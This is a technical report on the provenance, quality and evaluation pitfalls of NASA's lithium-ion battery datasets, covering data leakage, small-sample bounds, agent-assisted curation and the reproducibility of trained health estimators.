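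- A relay sometimes failed, leaving a pack at rest until somebody restarted the whole rig.
- Four packs stood idle for about 30 days, and their capacities were slightly off for a few days afterwards.
- The laboratory's temperature dropped for a while, and the capacity of the same four packs dropped with it.

A user who sees a dip in one of those four packs can therefore look up a likely cause, but the paper contradicts itself about two of them. In the passage on the idle packs, pack 0.2 moves from 16 amperes to 9.3 and pack 1.2 moves from 16 to 12.9. The table of loads and the description of the files have the two packs the other way round. The recorded current would quickly show which version is correct. The paper also describes the resistors that sense the current but does not report a calibration.

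### Checking the original set against a list

The original set needs such a record most. The table below compares NASA's text, including the notes for cells 5, 6, 7 and 18, with the facts a reviewer needs to judge a health label.

| Fact | What NASA provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Maker and model | "Commercially available" cells | Both names |
| Chemistry | Lithium-ion | The electrode materials |
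| Identity and earlier life | A number for each cell | Serial number, production batch, age and use before the tests |
| Test procedure | Charging current, stopping voltages and impedance frequencies | A stopping rule that fits the cold cells |
| Instruments | A list of types, such as voltmeter and ammeter | Models and serial numbers |
| Calibration | A field of "calibrated and smoothed" impedance | The method used for it, and any calibration of voltage, current or temperature |
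| Raw readings | Voltage, current, temperature and time | Little |
| Date of each run | Yes, to the second | Nothing |
| Processing | A capacity for each discharge | Whether it includes charge delivered below 2.7 volts |
| Anomalies | Nothing on the catalogue page | Which runs failed, and why |
| Version | A date of last modification | A version number, a hash and a list of changes |
| Licence | "No license information was provided" | Terms of use |

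The raw readings and dates are valuable because anyone can recalculate the labels from them, but no one can identify the cells' maker or chemistry from them. Dos Reis and colleagues consulted a public reference list of 18650 cells whenever a dataset's creators had not fully described theirs, but still "were unable to confirm the chemistry" of NASA's original cells.

The gap in the calibration record is just as serious for a safety argument, because the readings would look normal even if the ammeter had read high throughout.

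Users also can't tell what has changed since the first release. NASA says the data was last modified on 17 July 2025 but doesn't explain what was changed, even though the tests ended well over a decade earlier. The change may have been only to a web address. The metadata is dated August 2025 in one copy of the catalogue entry and January 2026 in the copy in NASA's older catalogue. Someone who downloaded the files in 2015 would have to compare them byte by byte with today's to find out whether they are the same.

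The licence terms are clearer. Dos Reis and colleagues report that NASA asks anyone publishing work based on its repository to acknowledge the repository and the data's donors. A company's lawyers might want more definite terms before the company uses the data to develop a product.

### Runs that failed

The catalogue page does not mention failed runs, but Lin and Li report that the documentation supplied with the files refers to abnormalities due to software errors or unknown causes, including tests that stopped before reaching the specified voltage. When a discharge stops early, less charge comes out, so the measured capacity for that run is too low and the cell seems to have aged suddenly.

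Olalde-Verano and colleagues found runs in which the measured capacity dropped to 0.0 milliampere-hours. They treated these as measurement faults and deleted any run whose state of health was more than 10 per cent lower than the previous run's. Lin and Li deleted the first cycle of every cell and "some special abnormal cycles", which they do not list. *Enhanced Gaussian Process Dynamical Models with Knowledge Transfer* (2022) kept the capacities of seven cells but left out all impedance measurements because they were so noisy.

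These decisions are sensible, but they mean that papers citing the same NASA dataset have used different data. The 10 per cent rule is also risky in a safety application, because a damaged cell can lose capacity suddenly and the rule would delete the evidence along with the software errors. NASA's notes on individual runs could help distinguish real capacity loss from software errors, except where NASA did not know the cause.

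### How facts drift from paper to paper

Later authors tend to fill gaps in NASA's record, and others can then cite their papers. The clearest example is the cells' chemistry, which is usually named after the material of the positive electrode. Chemistry affects how a cell's voltage falls during discharge and how the cell ages, so a network trained on one chemistry may be inaccurate for another.

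Lin and Li describe the original cells as NCA (nickel cobalt aluminium oxide), as do Olalde-Verano and colleagues. They may be right, but NASA's text doesn't give a chemistry, and neither paper explains how its authors established one. Lin and Li's table of specifications also names Idaho National Laboratory, although NASA says the data came from a rig at Ames. Lin and Li cite a 2008 article by Goebel and colleagues for the experiments, so the laboratory and the chemistry may both have come from an account of different cells.

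Other papers, such as those by Dos Reis and colleagues and by Fricke and colleagues, use the label LCO (lithium cobalt oxide) for the 28 cells in the randomised set. The Fricke paper has some authority here because Kulkarni, who co-wrote it, helped to make that set, but it gives no chemistry for the original 34 cells. A reader who comes across "NASA's LCO cells" could easily apply the label to the wrong collection, since both consist of 18650 cells tested at Ames.

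Shahrooei's survey *Comparison of open datasets for lithium ion battery testing* adds a few variations. The table compares the statements with NASA's text. "Unsupported" means that the text neither confirms nor contradicts a statement, which may still be true.

| Statement | Where it appears | NASA's text | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original cells are NCA | Lin and Li; Olalde-Verano and colleagues | No chemistry | Unsupported |
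| Idaho National Laboratory appears as a specification of the original cells | Lin and Li | Rig at NASA Ames; no mention of Idaho | Unsupported, and contradicted if it means the test site |
| The constant charging current was 1 A | Lin and Li | 1.5 A for cells 5, 6, 7 and 18 | Contradicted for those four |
| Cell 31 discharged at 1.5 A | Olalde-Verano and colleagues | No current for this cell in the general description | Unsupported; two other papers say 4 A |
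| Cells 5, 6 and 7 ran at 24 °C | Lin and Li; Olalde-Verano and colleagues | "Room temperature", plus a temperature field in each file | Consistent, and easy to check |
| Tests ended at 20 or 30 per cent fade | Lin and Li | 30 per cent | Unsupported for 20 |
| Tests ended at 12, 20 or 30 per cent fade | Fricke and colleagues | 30 per cent | Unsupported for 12 and 20 |
| Tests ended below 30 or 20 per cent of nominal capacity | dos Reis and colleagues | 30 per cent lost, so 70 per cent left | Contradicted; probably a slip for "fade" |
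| Tests ended at 70 or 80 per cent of initial capacity | Shahrooei | 70 per cent of rated capacity | Different reference |
| The first release was in 2008 | dos Reis and colleagues | First published 13 September 2010 | Different date |
| Currents in the randomised set stayed within 4 A | Fricke and colleagues; Shahrooei | Up to 5 A in two groups | Contradicted |

Several of these discrepancies may have innocent explanations. The 2010 date could be when NASA moved the files to a new site, and other papers date the data to 2007. The 12 and 20 per cent rules may come from the notes for particular groups of cells, which would also explain how NASA could test cells that started below 1.4 ampere-hours. A reader could settle the question about cell 31 by checking its recorded current.

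Whether a cell reached the end of its life during testing can depend on whether the threshold is based on rated or initial capacity. Cell 5 began at about 1.86 ampere-hours and, according to *ResearchClawBench* (2026), finished at 1.33. NASA's rule, based on rated capacity, puts the end of life at 1.40, which the cell reached during the test. A threshold of 70 per cent of initial capacity would be 1.30, which the cell had not reached when the test stopped. Its remaining useful life would then be unknown, and the battery network would have no end of life to learn from for that cell.

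Even the word "cycle" is ambiguous. *ResearchClawBench* gives cell 5 a total of 168 discharge cycles, then uses "cycle 293" as an example from the middle of its life. The two numbers are compatible because NASA's files use "cycle" for every entry in the list, including charges and impedance tests. Inconsistent descriptions are evidently not limited to NASA's data. The same document describes a set of cells from the University of Maryland as cylindrical with one chemistry, while dos Reis and colleagues describe them as flat and box-shaped with another.

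### Copies under other names

Fei's page has useful notes on cells 5, 6, 7 and 18. It lists Chen Fei as the author and a Chinese research foundation as the funder, and its description does not mention NASA. The page has more than 11,000 views and its own DOI, a permanent identifier that scholars use in citations. On the same site, Song's *NASA* and Chen's *NASA lithium ion battery dataset* repeat NASA's descriptions, each under another name and DOI.

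A German research library's catalogue entry for the *NASA Battery Data Set* (2024) credits Richardson, Osborne and Howey and assigns another DOI. The entry points to a 2017 journal paper, so the cataloguer may have mistaken people who used the data for the people who produced it.

The readings may all be unchanged, but a reader who follows a DOI to trace the data to its source may end up with a person who never tested a cell. This could also lead to leakage, because a developer could train on a copy credited to Fei, test on NASA's original and believe that the two came from different laboratories. Comparing hashes would catch this if the files were identical, but not if somebody had saved the readings in a new format.

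### How BatteryLake rebuilds missing records

Cleaning this up by hand is slow, and the problem extends well beyond NASA's data. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026), which gathers data from batteries in service, found no common convention for identifiers, labels or the meaning of a field. In *BatteryLake*, Zhu, Wang and Wen (July 2026) described a system that uses AI agents to do much of the cleaning. They worried that a language model would guess a missing fact, such as a battery's chemistry, and that the guess would spread to everything built on the data, so the system has to quote a source for each fact or leave it blank.

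An agent starts with the dataset's web page and looks for facts such as chemistry, maker, capacity, temperature and licence. For each one, it must quote the words that support its answer or record that the fact is not on the page. An ordinary program then searches the page for the quotation and discards the answer if the quotation is missing. The agent may not infer a chemistry from a dataset's name, or a shape from a familiar cell model.

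The agent then checks the accompanying paper, but only for facts that are still blank or doubtful. An answer from the paper replaces one from the web page only if the agent assigns it higher confidence, and the record shows the source of each answer. If the two sources disagree, a person sees both quotations and decides.

People also review every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold high for chemistry and capacity, so that a person almost always checks them, and lower for details that matter less. Suppose the system accepts 80 per cent of its answers without detailed review and 5 per cent of those are wrong. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the share of wrong answers in the finished record is:

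0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, or 4 per cent

Raising the threshold should reduce the errors but give the reviewers more work. Zhu and colleagues write that they report the full trade-off between the two, but the paper contains neither the trade-off curve nor a measured error rate. The method is promising, but readers can't yet judge how well it works without these results.

A second agent converts the readings. It works out which column contains the voltage, which the current, and whether a positive current means charging or discharging. After a person has confirmed this, the agent writes a conversion program and runs it. The output then has to pass 26 rules, which fall into four groups:

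- Validity: the required columns exist, with the right types and units.
- Completeness: few readings or cycles are missing.
- Consistency: time runs forwards, cycle numbers have no gaps, and the current keeps one sign convention.
- Accuracy: the values are physically plausible. For example, the charge that comes out of a cell in each cycle must be between 95 and 105 per cent of the charge that went in.

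If the output breaks a rule, the agent receives the error report and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Contributors run all this on their own computers, so BatteryLake receives a report that the data passed but does not repeat the check.

Several of these rules would help with NASA's files. Cycles with a negative duration, like those in cells 16 and 17 of the randomised set, break the rule about time. A discharge cut short by a software error would probably break the rule about charge, since most of the charge put into the cell was never drawn out. The rules can't show what caused the error, but they would at least keep the short discharge from being mistaken for a sign of wear.

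The agent should find no chemistry for the original set on NASA's page and leave the field blank, which would already be better than confidently entering "NCA". The danger comes in the second step if somebody supplies Lin and Li's paper as the companion, because the agent will find "NCA" there and can quote it accurately. A reviewer would see that the chemistry came from a paper and not from NASA, but would still have to know that Lin and Li had not made the cells or run the tests.

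Zhu and colleagues concede that their system cannot detect a source page that is itself wrong. For example, NASA's "Low-Temperature" title is wrong, but a quotation of it would be genuine. One of the 26 rules compares the cell's measured temperature with the stated conditions, and it might catch the mistake if someone had converted "low" into a number.

Only 12 of the collection's 41 registered datasets, from 12 institutions, have passed every stage of the process, according to the paper's table. The abstract describes the benchmark as 41 curated datasets from more than 25 institutions. The 12 that passed contain about 720 cells and 323,000 cycles, which is a useful amount of data, but an engineer who picks one of the 41 should check whether it has completed the process.

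No rule of this kind would detect a badly calibrated ammeter. If the same instrument reads 2 per cent high during both charging and discharging, the errors cancel in the ratio of charge out to charge in, and the cell passes even though every recorded capacity is 2 per cent too high. Detecting that error would require NASA's calibration records or one of the original instruments.

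## What a good result on NASA battery data shows

Researchers still use NASA's battery files despite the gaps in their record, and some report very small errors. In 2026 one team estimated the state of health of a NASA cell with a mean absolute error (the average size of the error, ignoring its sign) of 0.45 per cent. Whether this makes a network trained on NASA data nearly ready for use in an electric bus's controller depends on how many cells the team tested, how it kept them apart from the training data, and how closely they resemble the cells in the bus.

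### What a shared dataset is good for

Ageing a cell to the end of its life takes months and ties up a test channel, so many people who design estimators can't produce their own data. With a public dataset, they can compare methods on the same cells, and readers can repeat a published calculation and look for mistakes. Outside users found several of the faults in NASA's files, such as the cycles with a negative duration, which they could not have done with a battery maker's private records.

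Teams must share more than the data files for their results to be compared fairly. Zhu and colleagues observe that studies differ in how they divide the records into cycles, define labels and split the data, which makes published comparisons hard to reproduce. BatteryLake therefore exports each experiment as a package that fixes the split, inputs, settings and code.

Even the choice of reference capacity changes the score. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation*, estimated health from the way a cell charges. When they divided each measured capacity by 1.86 ampere-hours, the root-mean-square error was 4.69 per cent. When they divided by the rated 2.0, it fell to 4.36. They point out that the error fell because a larger divisor shrinks every percentage, not because the model was better. They describe 1.86 as the maximum observed capacity,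 yet 38 of their 623 labels exceed 100 per cent, so at least one cell must have held more than that.

Comparisons can also mislead when the models receive different inputs. *Hybrid Deep Learning with Temporal Data Augmentation* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its network, CDFormer, forecasts the capacity of NASA cells better than six earlier models. The earlier models received only past capacities, while CDFormer also received average voltage, current and temperature, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the new design. The paper's comparison of CDFormer with simpler versions of the same network is more informative. CDFormer again had the lowest capacity error, but two of the simpler versions predicted the end of life slightly better.

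Public test cells also become less reliable for evaluating models as more teams reuse them. If each team tries several designs and publishes the one that beats the previous record, the field is using the test cells to choose its models. After more than a decade of this, the best published score on a handful of NASA cells probably overstates how well the model would do on new cells, even if every team behaved properly.

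### Three scores from 2026

The 0.45 per cent comes from Eleftheriadis, Kyrgios and Leva (2026), in *State of Health Estimation using Convolutional and Bidirectional LSTM Neural Networks*. Their best network for the NASA data has convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in a curve, followed by recurrent layers, which process the curve in sequence. The table compares its result with those of the two studies above, which used the same four cells (5, 6, 7 and 18).

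| Study | Task | Split | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleftheriadis and colleagues | Health from part of a discharge | Trained on three cells, tested on cell 7 | Mean absolute error 0.45% |
| Tian and colleagues | Future capacity from earlier cycles | Each cell held out in turn | Mean absolute error 0.059 Ah, or 2.9% of rated capacity; end-of-life cycle wrong by 24% |
| Le and Nguyen | Health from a charge | Discharges shuffled at random | Root-mean-square error 2.22% |
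| Le and Nguyen | Health from a charge | Each cell held out in turn | Root-mean-square error 4.86% |

The methods cannot be ranked from the table because they were tested on different tasks. Forecasting is harder than estimating present health, and a small average error in capacity can still mean a large error in predicted lifetime. For a cell that reaches its end of life after 120 discharges, a 24 per cent error in predicted lifetime is about 29 discharges.

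Eleftheriadis and colleagues made their task easier by giving the network the incremental capacity curve between 4.1 and 3.4 volts, which shows how much charge the cell delivers for each small drop in voltage. The area under that curve is the charge delivered in that range, which is a large part of the capacity the network has to estimate. This is a sensible use of the physics, but the method needs a steady discharge through that range, and a bus rarely discharges its battery that way.

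The score is also the best of 65 results on the same test cell, from thirteen network designs that the team tried with five combinations of inputs. Some of the others had errors of about 3 per cent. One simple network's error rose from 0.56 per cent with the incremental capacity curve alone to 3.02 per cent when the team added two more inputs. Because the errors vary so much on a single cell, some of the best network's advantage may be luck. A much smaller recurrent network had an error of 0.53 per cent with about 1/1,400 of the arithmetic, and one test cell is too few to show that the larger network is better.

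Le and Nguyen show how much the choice of cell can matter. Their main model had a root-mean-square error of 3.3 per cent on cell 5 and 6.4 per cent on cell 6. Eleftheriadis and colleagues could have learned more by holding out each of the four cells in turn, as the other two teams did.

### From NASA's name to trust in a model

A developer may also appeal to the source: the data is NASA's, so the model can be trusted. For this to follow, four things have to be true:

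1. NASA's staff measured the cells competently.
2. The published files accurately contain what they measured.
3. The developer used the files correctly.
4. The NASA cells are relevant to the battery in which the network will work.

NASA's reputation is good evidence that the measurements were competent and some evidence that the release is accurate. It is not evidence that someone else has used the files correctly, or that the data are relevant to the battery that person has in mind. An engineer who is 90 per cent sure of each of these four statements, given the ones before it, is only 66 per cent sure of all four (0.9⁴ = 0.66).

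The group at Ames probably measured current accurately enough for its purpose, which was to record cells running to failure. A small error in the current hardly matters for that, but it does matter for an estimator with a reported average error of 0.45 per cent. An ammeter that read 1 per cent high would shift a typical label by about 0.9 percentage points, twice the reported error, and the error could not be detected from the score.

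The release is mostly sound for these four cells, and anyone can recalculate their capacities from the raw readings. It is less sound elsewhere, since the title of one group in the randomised set mislabels room-temperature tests as low-temperature.

Small mistakes about the dataset can lead people to misuse it. Le and Nguyen write that the discharges continued until 2.7 volts, but NASA's notes give that limit only for cell 5, so their labels may not all measure the same thing. Tian and colleagues list the stopping voltages correctly but name Panasonic as the manufacturer, which is not in NASA's description. A developer with a Panasonic pack might wrongly take that as evidence that the data is relevant to their pack.

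Patil (2026), in *Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches*, infers data quality from the application instead of the institution. The paper uses a different NASA collection, from ground tests of a sub-scale electric Edge 540, an aerobatic aircraft. Patil reasons that aircraft have to meet higher safety standards and "therefore the data quality is generally of a high standard", though "generally" allows for exceptions. Patil's better reason for choosing the data is that it comes from batteries in realistic use.

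The inference is still weak. Strict safety standards apply to equipment used in flight, but they don't necessarily apply to logs from a ground experiment with a reduced-size aircraft. High stakes also don't show that anyone checked the data. Patil reports a few erroneous and missing values, and says that the lack of repeated tests made it impossible to evaluate the uncertainty of the predictions. The quantity to be predicted also needs checking, because the paper describes it as an estimate of remaining flying time in one place and as directly measured in another. If another program produced the estimate, the network may have learned to reproduce that program's errors.

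Patil trained on eight test runs and kept the ninth for testing, which is better than shuffling the rows. The best of four networks had a mean squared error of 2,717 on that run, or about 52 seconds, while the other three had errors of 109 to 189 seconds. Patil recommends choosing between networks by their test error, so the 52 seconds is probably optimistic. Patil aims to warn the pilot at least two minutes before the battery drops below 30 per cent charge, and an error of 52 seconds would use up much of that margin.

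### How neighbouring cycles leak into the test data

Using the data correctly depends above all on how it is split. BatteryLake requires every experiment to declare one of three kinds of split, which the table illustrates with the four NASA cells.

| Split | Training data | Test data | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 per cent of the discharges from all four cells, shuffled | The other 20 per cent | How well the model fills gaps in the record of a cell it already knows |
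| Temporal | The first 100 discharges of each cell | The later ones | How well it follows a known cell into old age |
| Whole-cell | Every discharge of cells 5, 6 and 18 | Every discharge of cell 7 | How well it estimates the health of a new cell |

The bus contains none of the training cells, so its developers need a whole-cell split. A random split can give a model a good test score even if it has learned nothing general about ageing.

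Cell 5 lost an average of about 0.003 ampere-hours, or 0.16 points of health, with each discharge. If the shuffle puts discharge 81 in the test data, the chance that discharges 80 and 82 both land there too is about 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so the training data almost always contains at least one neighbour. That neighbour comes from the same cell at nearly the same age, and its voltage and temperature curves are almost identical to those of discharge 81.

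A program could therefore estimate the health at discharge 81 by finding the most similar curve in its training data and copying the label. If it found the neighbour every time, its typical error on this cell would be about 0.16 points, but a new cell would have no neighbour in the training data to copy from.

Real models don't find the neighbour as reliably, but they benefit in the same way. Le and Nguyen tested four methods based on decision trees, which are not neural networks but can exploit the same leak. The average root-mean-square error was 2.22 per cent with a random split, but more than twice as high, at 4.86 per cent, when they held out whole cells from the same data. They advise users to expect an error of 4 to 5 per cent on a new battery.

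They also underestimate the risk that an error of 5 per cent will delay maintenance, which they argue is unlikely. With the threshold at 80 per cent, a controller that overstates health by five points would keep a cell in service until its true health was 75 per cent. At cell 5's average rate of ageing, that is about 30 discharges too late.

A temporal split was harder still. When Le and Nguyen trained the model on early cycles and tested it on late ones, its predictions were worse than guessing the average health of the test cycles every time. One likely reason is that a model built from decision trees has little ability to predict health values lower than any in its training data, and those low values matter most in a vehicle.

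Splitting by cell does not prevent every leak. If developers rescale their inputs using the highest and lowest readings in the whole dataset, information from the test cells enters training. The list of cells can also contain mistakes. Eleftheriadis and colleagues write that they trained on cells 1 to 8 of a second dataset, from Oxford University, and tested on cell 8. They may have meant "1 to 7", but as written, the test cell was also a training cell.

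*Joint Remaining Useful Life Prediction and Capacity Estimation of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) describes a study that followed better practice. The study kept all the data from each cell in one set and calculated its preprocessing values from the training cells alone. For one dataset, the training and validation cells came from batches dated May and June 2017, and the test cells came from a batch dated April 2018. The test therefore covered a new batch and new charging procedures as well as new cells.

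*MagBridge-Battery* (2026), a synthetic dataset for battery diagnosis, comes with two splits. The recommended split keeps each cell in a single subset. The other, which the publishers include only as a warning, has 59 cells that appear in more than one subset. A developer can train on each split and compare the scores to measure how much this leakage raises them.

### Four cells are four tests

Even a perfect whole-cell split leaves very few cells. Suppose a developer tests a finished network on four new cells and counts a cell as a failure if the network ever overstates its health by more than five points. None of the four fails. The formula for 3,000 failure-free tests works for four cells too, with *q* now the share of all such cells on which the network would fail:

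(1 − *q*)⁴ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

The developer can't rule out that the network fails on half of all cells, because such a network would still pass on four cells in a row about one time in sixteen.

The four NASA cells supply 623 usable discharges. Somebody who treated these as independent tests would calculate a bound of 0.48 per cent, about a hundred times lower. But another hundred discharges from cell 5 are more evidence about cell 5 and almost none about a cell from another production batch. The bound on the share of failing cells depends only on the number of cells tested:

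| Cells tested without a failure | Upper bound on the share of cells that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 34 | 8.4% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The first row applies to any network tested on a single held-out cell, however small its error. Even these bounds hold only if the test cells are a random sample of the cells in use, and NASA's four cells are not a random sample of the cells in a bus fleet. Holding out each cell in turn produces four networks with one test cell each, so it tests the training method. If the developer then trains a final network on all four cells, none of the four is left to test it.

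An average over many cells can also hide a bad one. Liu (2026) found this in *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises*, with public data on 124 cells made for fast charging. Liu used conformal prediction, which puts an interval around each estimate. The developer measures a model's errors on data kept for calibration, then makes the intervals wide enough that about 90 per cent of future ones should contain the true value.

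Under random splits, 90.6 per cent of the intervals contained the cell's true health. But the figure was below 85 per cent for 28 per cent of the cells, and typically only 64 per cent for the worst cell. With the dataset creators' split, it was 1.4 per cent for the worst cell. A fleet manager would see a good average even though the driver with that cell had an estimate that was almost always wrong. Liu therefore recommends reporting results for the worst cell as well as for the fleet.

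### Whether the result transfers to another battery

The NASA cells are small, of unknown chemistry, and were discharged at a constant current at room temperature. An estimator that works on a new cell of that kind may still fail on a different kind of battery. The best way to find out is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another.

*An open access tool for exploring machine learning model choice*, a 2022 study by the battery software company Voltaiq, examined a widely cited lifetime model that Severson and colleagues had developed on the same 124 fast-charging cells. The model's error was below 16 per cent on those cells. On other datasets, a version with one input had errors of 17 to 30 per cent, and a version with five inputs predicted physically impossible lifetimes for many cells because the extra inputs had made it fit the original cells too closely. After retraining on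 a mixture of datasets, the errors on all of them were below 23 per cent.

Changing how a battery is used can make lifetime predictions less accurate, even if the cell stays the same. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data*, aged 225 cells under many combinations of charging rate, discharging rate and depth of discharge. Their lifetime predictions had an average error of 15.1 per cent for cells used like the training cells and, at best, 21.8 per cent for cells used differently.

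More recent results on state of health are no more reassuring. Liu applied intervals calibrated on the fast-charging cells to eight Oxford cells with a different chemistry, shape and pattern of use. Only 28.6 per cent of the intervals contained the true state of health, against a target of 90 per cent. A correction that favoured the most similar calibration cells raised this to 37.6 per cent. When Liu instead calibrated on the Oxford cells themselves, holding out one at a time, coverage was 93.3 per cent overall and 68.6 per cent for the worst cell. The method could therefore work on Oxford cells, but calibrating it on the other dataset was of little use.

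Liu also cites a study by Gül that uses cells from NASA, Oxford and CALCE, a research centre at the University of Maryland. In that study, the share of correct intervals fell from 90.3 to 22.1 per cent under new operating conditions. Gül could restore it only by adding new measurements from the target cells.

Pregowska and Marynowicz (2026), in *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries*, are more optimistic. They use data from NASA, CALCE and Iowa State University and describe their early lifetime predictions as robust across datasets. But they report the same correlations, and the same 251 cells, for all the datasets together as for the Iowa State cells alone, so the combined figures add no evidence about NASA's cells.

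Transfer can work if the developer has some cells of the new kind. *Diagnostic-free onboard battery health assessment* (2025) trained a model on one large dataset, adjusted it with about a third of the cells from another, and tested it on the rest. NASA's data could likewise be a cheap starting point, but the developer would still have to age and measure cells of the target type. The variety of those cells matters more than the number of cycles from each, as Liu also found for calibration data on both datasets in that study.

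### A dataset closer to flight

A developer working on an aircraft could start from more relevant data than those from NASA's original cells. Dikmen (2026), in *nBMS, a Neuromorphic Battery Management System*, used a public dataset of 22 cells for eVTOL aircraft, which take off and land vertically on electric power. The cells went through repeated missions, each with a heavy load at take-off, a lighter load in cruise and a heavy load at landing. The dataset identifies the cell as Sony-Murata's VTC-6, so a developer can at least check whether the aircraft uses the same one.

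Dikmen estimated state of charge, not state of health, so the errors are not comparable with those above, but the testing method is still instructive. Dikmen first held out five whole cells, then divided all 22 into five groups and held out each group in turn, retraining every time. A standard recurrent network had an error of 1.74 per cent on the five cells but 3.20 per cent across the groups. Reporting only the first figure would have understated the error by almost half.

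Five cells were also few enough to overfit. Dikmen ran an automatic search for better settings for a spiking network, a type designed to use very little power. The search improved the score on the five held-out cells but raised the error across the groups from 2.82 to 3.38 per cent. Dikmen rejected the new settings and reported the failure. In the NASA study with 65 results for one test cell, this check would have required testing the other cells too.

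The aviation data is limited to 22 cells of one type, all tested only in the laboratory. Dikmen refers to a "real flight segment" when describing the hardware test, but acknowledges elsewhere that the data comes from bench cycling. The missions imitate a flight's electrical load, and a test in an instrumented aircraft still has to be done.

### Tests before using the network in another pack

Suppose a developer has trained a health estimator on NASA's cells and wants to use it in a bus. The NASA score is a reason to continue the project, but most of the evidence has to come from the bus's own type of battery. The developer would need at least the following tests:

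1. **New cells of the right type.** The developer freezes the network, then measures cells that nobody used to train or adjust it. They should come from several production batches and cover the design domain, including cold, worn cells. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails on at most 5 per cent of cells, the developer needs 59 without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs 93, and the developer has to choose between the two plans before testing starts.
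2. **A simple competitor.** The developer compares the network with an estimate based only on the battery's age and the charge that has passed through it. If the network is no better, it has probably learned the usual rate of ageing and will miss the cell that ages unusually fast.
3. **Complete packs.** In a string of cells connected in series, the weakest cell limits the whole string. If 99 cells have a health of 90 per cent and one has 75, the discharge has to stop when the weak cell is empty. An average over the string would be 89.85 per cent, far above what the string can deliver. Single-cell data contains no examples of this.
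4. **The bus's own sensors.** The bus may record fewer and coarser readings than NASA's rig did. The developer should repeat the tests with readings from the actual controller, and add realistic noise and sensor faults.
5. **The actual computer.** Dikmen put the spiking network on a programmable chip after it had passed three kinds of simulation. The first three versions on the chip all gave wrong outputs, each in a different way, because the design software had built one part of the circuit incorrectly.
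6. **A trial without control.** The network runs in several buses through a winter and a summer, but the existing controller continues to make the decisions. Technicians regularly discharge the packs fully to measure their true capacity, and the developer reports the largest overestimate for each pack as well as the average error.

If the supplier later changes the cell, the developer has to repeat at least the tests on new cells and complete packs.

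## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data

Suppose the battery network passes its tests, goes into service, and one January overstates the health of a worn pack by twelve points. The bus stops on a hill with charge still showing on the gauge. An investigator will want to know which data went into the network, and which of that data caused the bad estimate. A careful developer can answer the first question completely from its records. Answering the second requires working out what the network would have done if the data had been different, and researchers are still developing ways to do that for neural networks.

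### Linking requirements, data and network

In 2018 Aravantinos and Diehl proposed links to replace the ones that engineers lose when they have no low-level requirements. They start with a domain coverage model, which divides the intended use into parts, so that "urban traffic" becomes one-way streets, roundabouts and so on. For the battery network, one part might be worn cells below freezing under heavy current. Each discharge in the dataset links to its part, and each part links to a requirement. A part with no discharges is a gap in the dataset. If the parts are too broad, thousands of examples link to the same one, and the link doesn't justify any particular example. If they are too narrow, most stay empty. Aravantinos and Diehl don't settle how broad the parts should be.

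Other links connect each version of the dataset to the weights trained on it, and each version of the network to the one before. Developers find a good network largely by trial and error, so often the only justification for a design is that it scored better than the last one. Aravantinos and Diehl want developers to record every version with its score and the reason for the change. They concede that a developer could deliver only the final attempt and claim it was the first.

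A more direct link, from each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, was rejected because a reviewer could not interpret such links, although software could produce them.

The computer-safety conference SAFECOMP rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper in 2019, and they printed the reviews at the end of it. One reviewer praised the links between versions and scores, but objected that linking requirements to data gives no confidence that the network will meet those requirements. The objection is correct, but it also applies to traces in ordinary software.

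*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework that links requirements, data, code, training runs and test results. The team, at the aviation company Xwing, built part of it for a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. The images never change, but people correct the boxes drawn around the aircraft, and each correction creates a new version of the box. A dataset is a list of images with a particular version of each box. A reviewer can start from a test score, find the network and dataset behind it, and see when and how a given box changed.

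The team demonstrated this on 724 training images and 379 test images, and the detector reached an average precision of 79 per cent. Each image was labelled with the distance to the other aircraft, so the team could divide the test images into four distance bands and confirm that the detector did worse at long range. Under the framework, final test data should come from separate flights, but the account of the demonstration records only that the team split its labelled images in two. The team did not intend to certify this network.

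Both were early proposals. EASA's 2024 concept paper has since asked applicants for much of the same record-keeping, without prescribing either method.

### Rebuilding the same network

The strictest test of a training record is to retrain the network from it and compare the new weights with the originals. If the weights match byte for byte, the record is almost certainly complete, because an unrecorded training file would have changed them. If they differ, the cause may be a missing file or something harmless.

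Random numbers are the most obvious harmless cause. Training uses them to set the initial weights and shuffle the examples. A program generates them from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them.

Hardware can also affect the trained weights, because computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) divides long sums among many small processors, and a different GPU or driver may divide them differently. Over thousands of training steps, the tiny rounding differences can grow into visibly different weights.

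Gariel and colleagues therefore switch on deterministic GPU operations, which always add in the same order. At the start of each training run, their software also records the versions of everything involved. They write that they can then reproduce a network byte for byte. For the battery network, a developer would need to store the following:

| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact training and validation data, with the preprocessing code | A corrected label gives a different network |
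| Initial weights | They may come from earlier training on other data, as Xwing's did |
| Network structure, loss, learning rate and number of steps | They determine every update |
| All random seeds | They fix the order of the examples and any other random choices |
| Training code and the version of every library | An update can change a default setting or the rounding |
| GPU model, driver and deterministic settings | They affect the order of addition |
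| Final weights, with a hash | They still work when nobody can rebuild the network |

The final weights are the most important item to store. Twenty years after training, the right GPU may be impossible to find, but an investigator can still run the stored network on the readings from the failed bus.

Changing the random seed affects some types of model more than others. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared pipelines that differed only in their seeds. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, gave identical results with every seed. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, a new seed changed which of two methods looked better in 10.4 per cent of comparisons.

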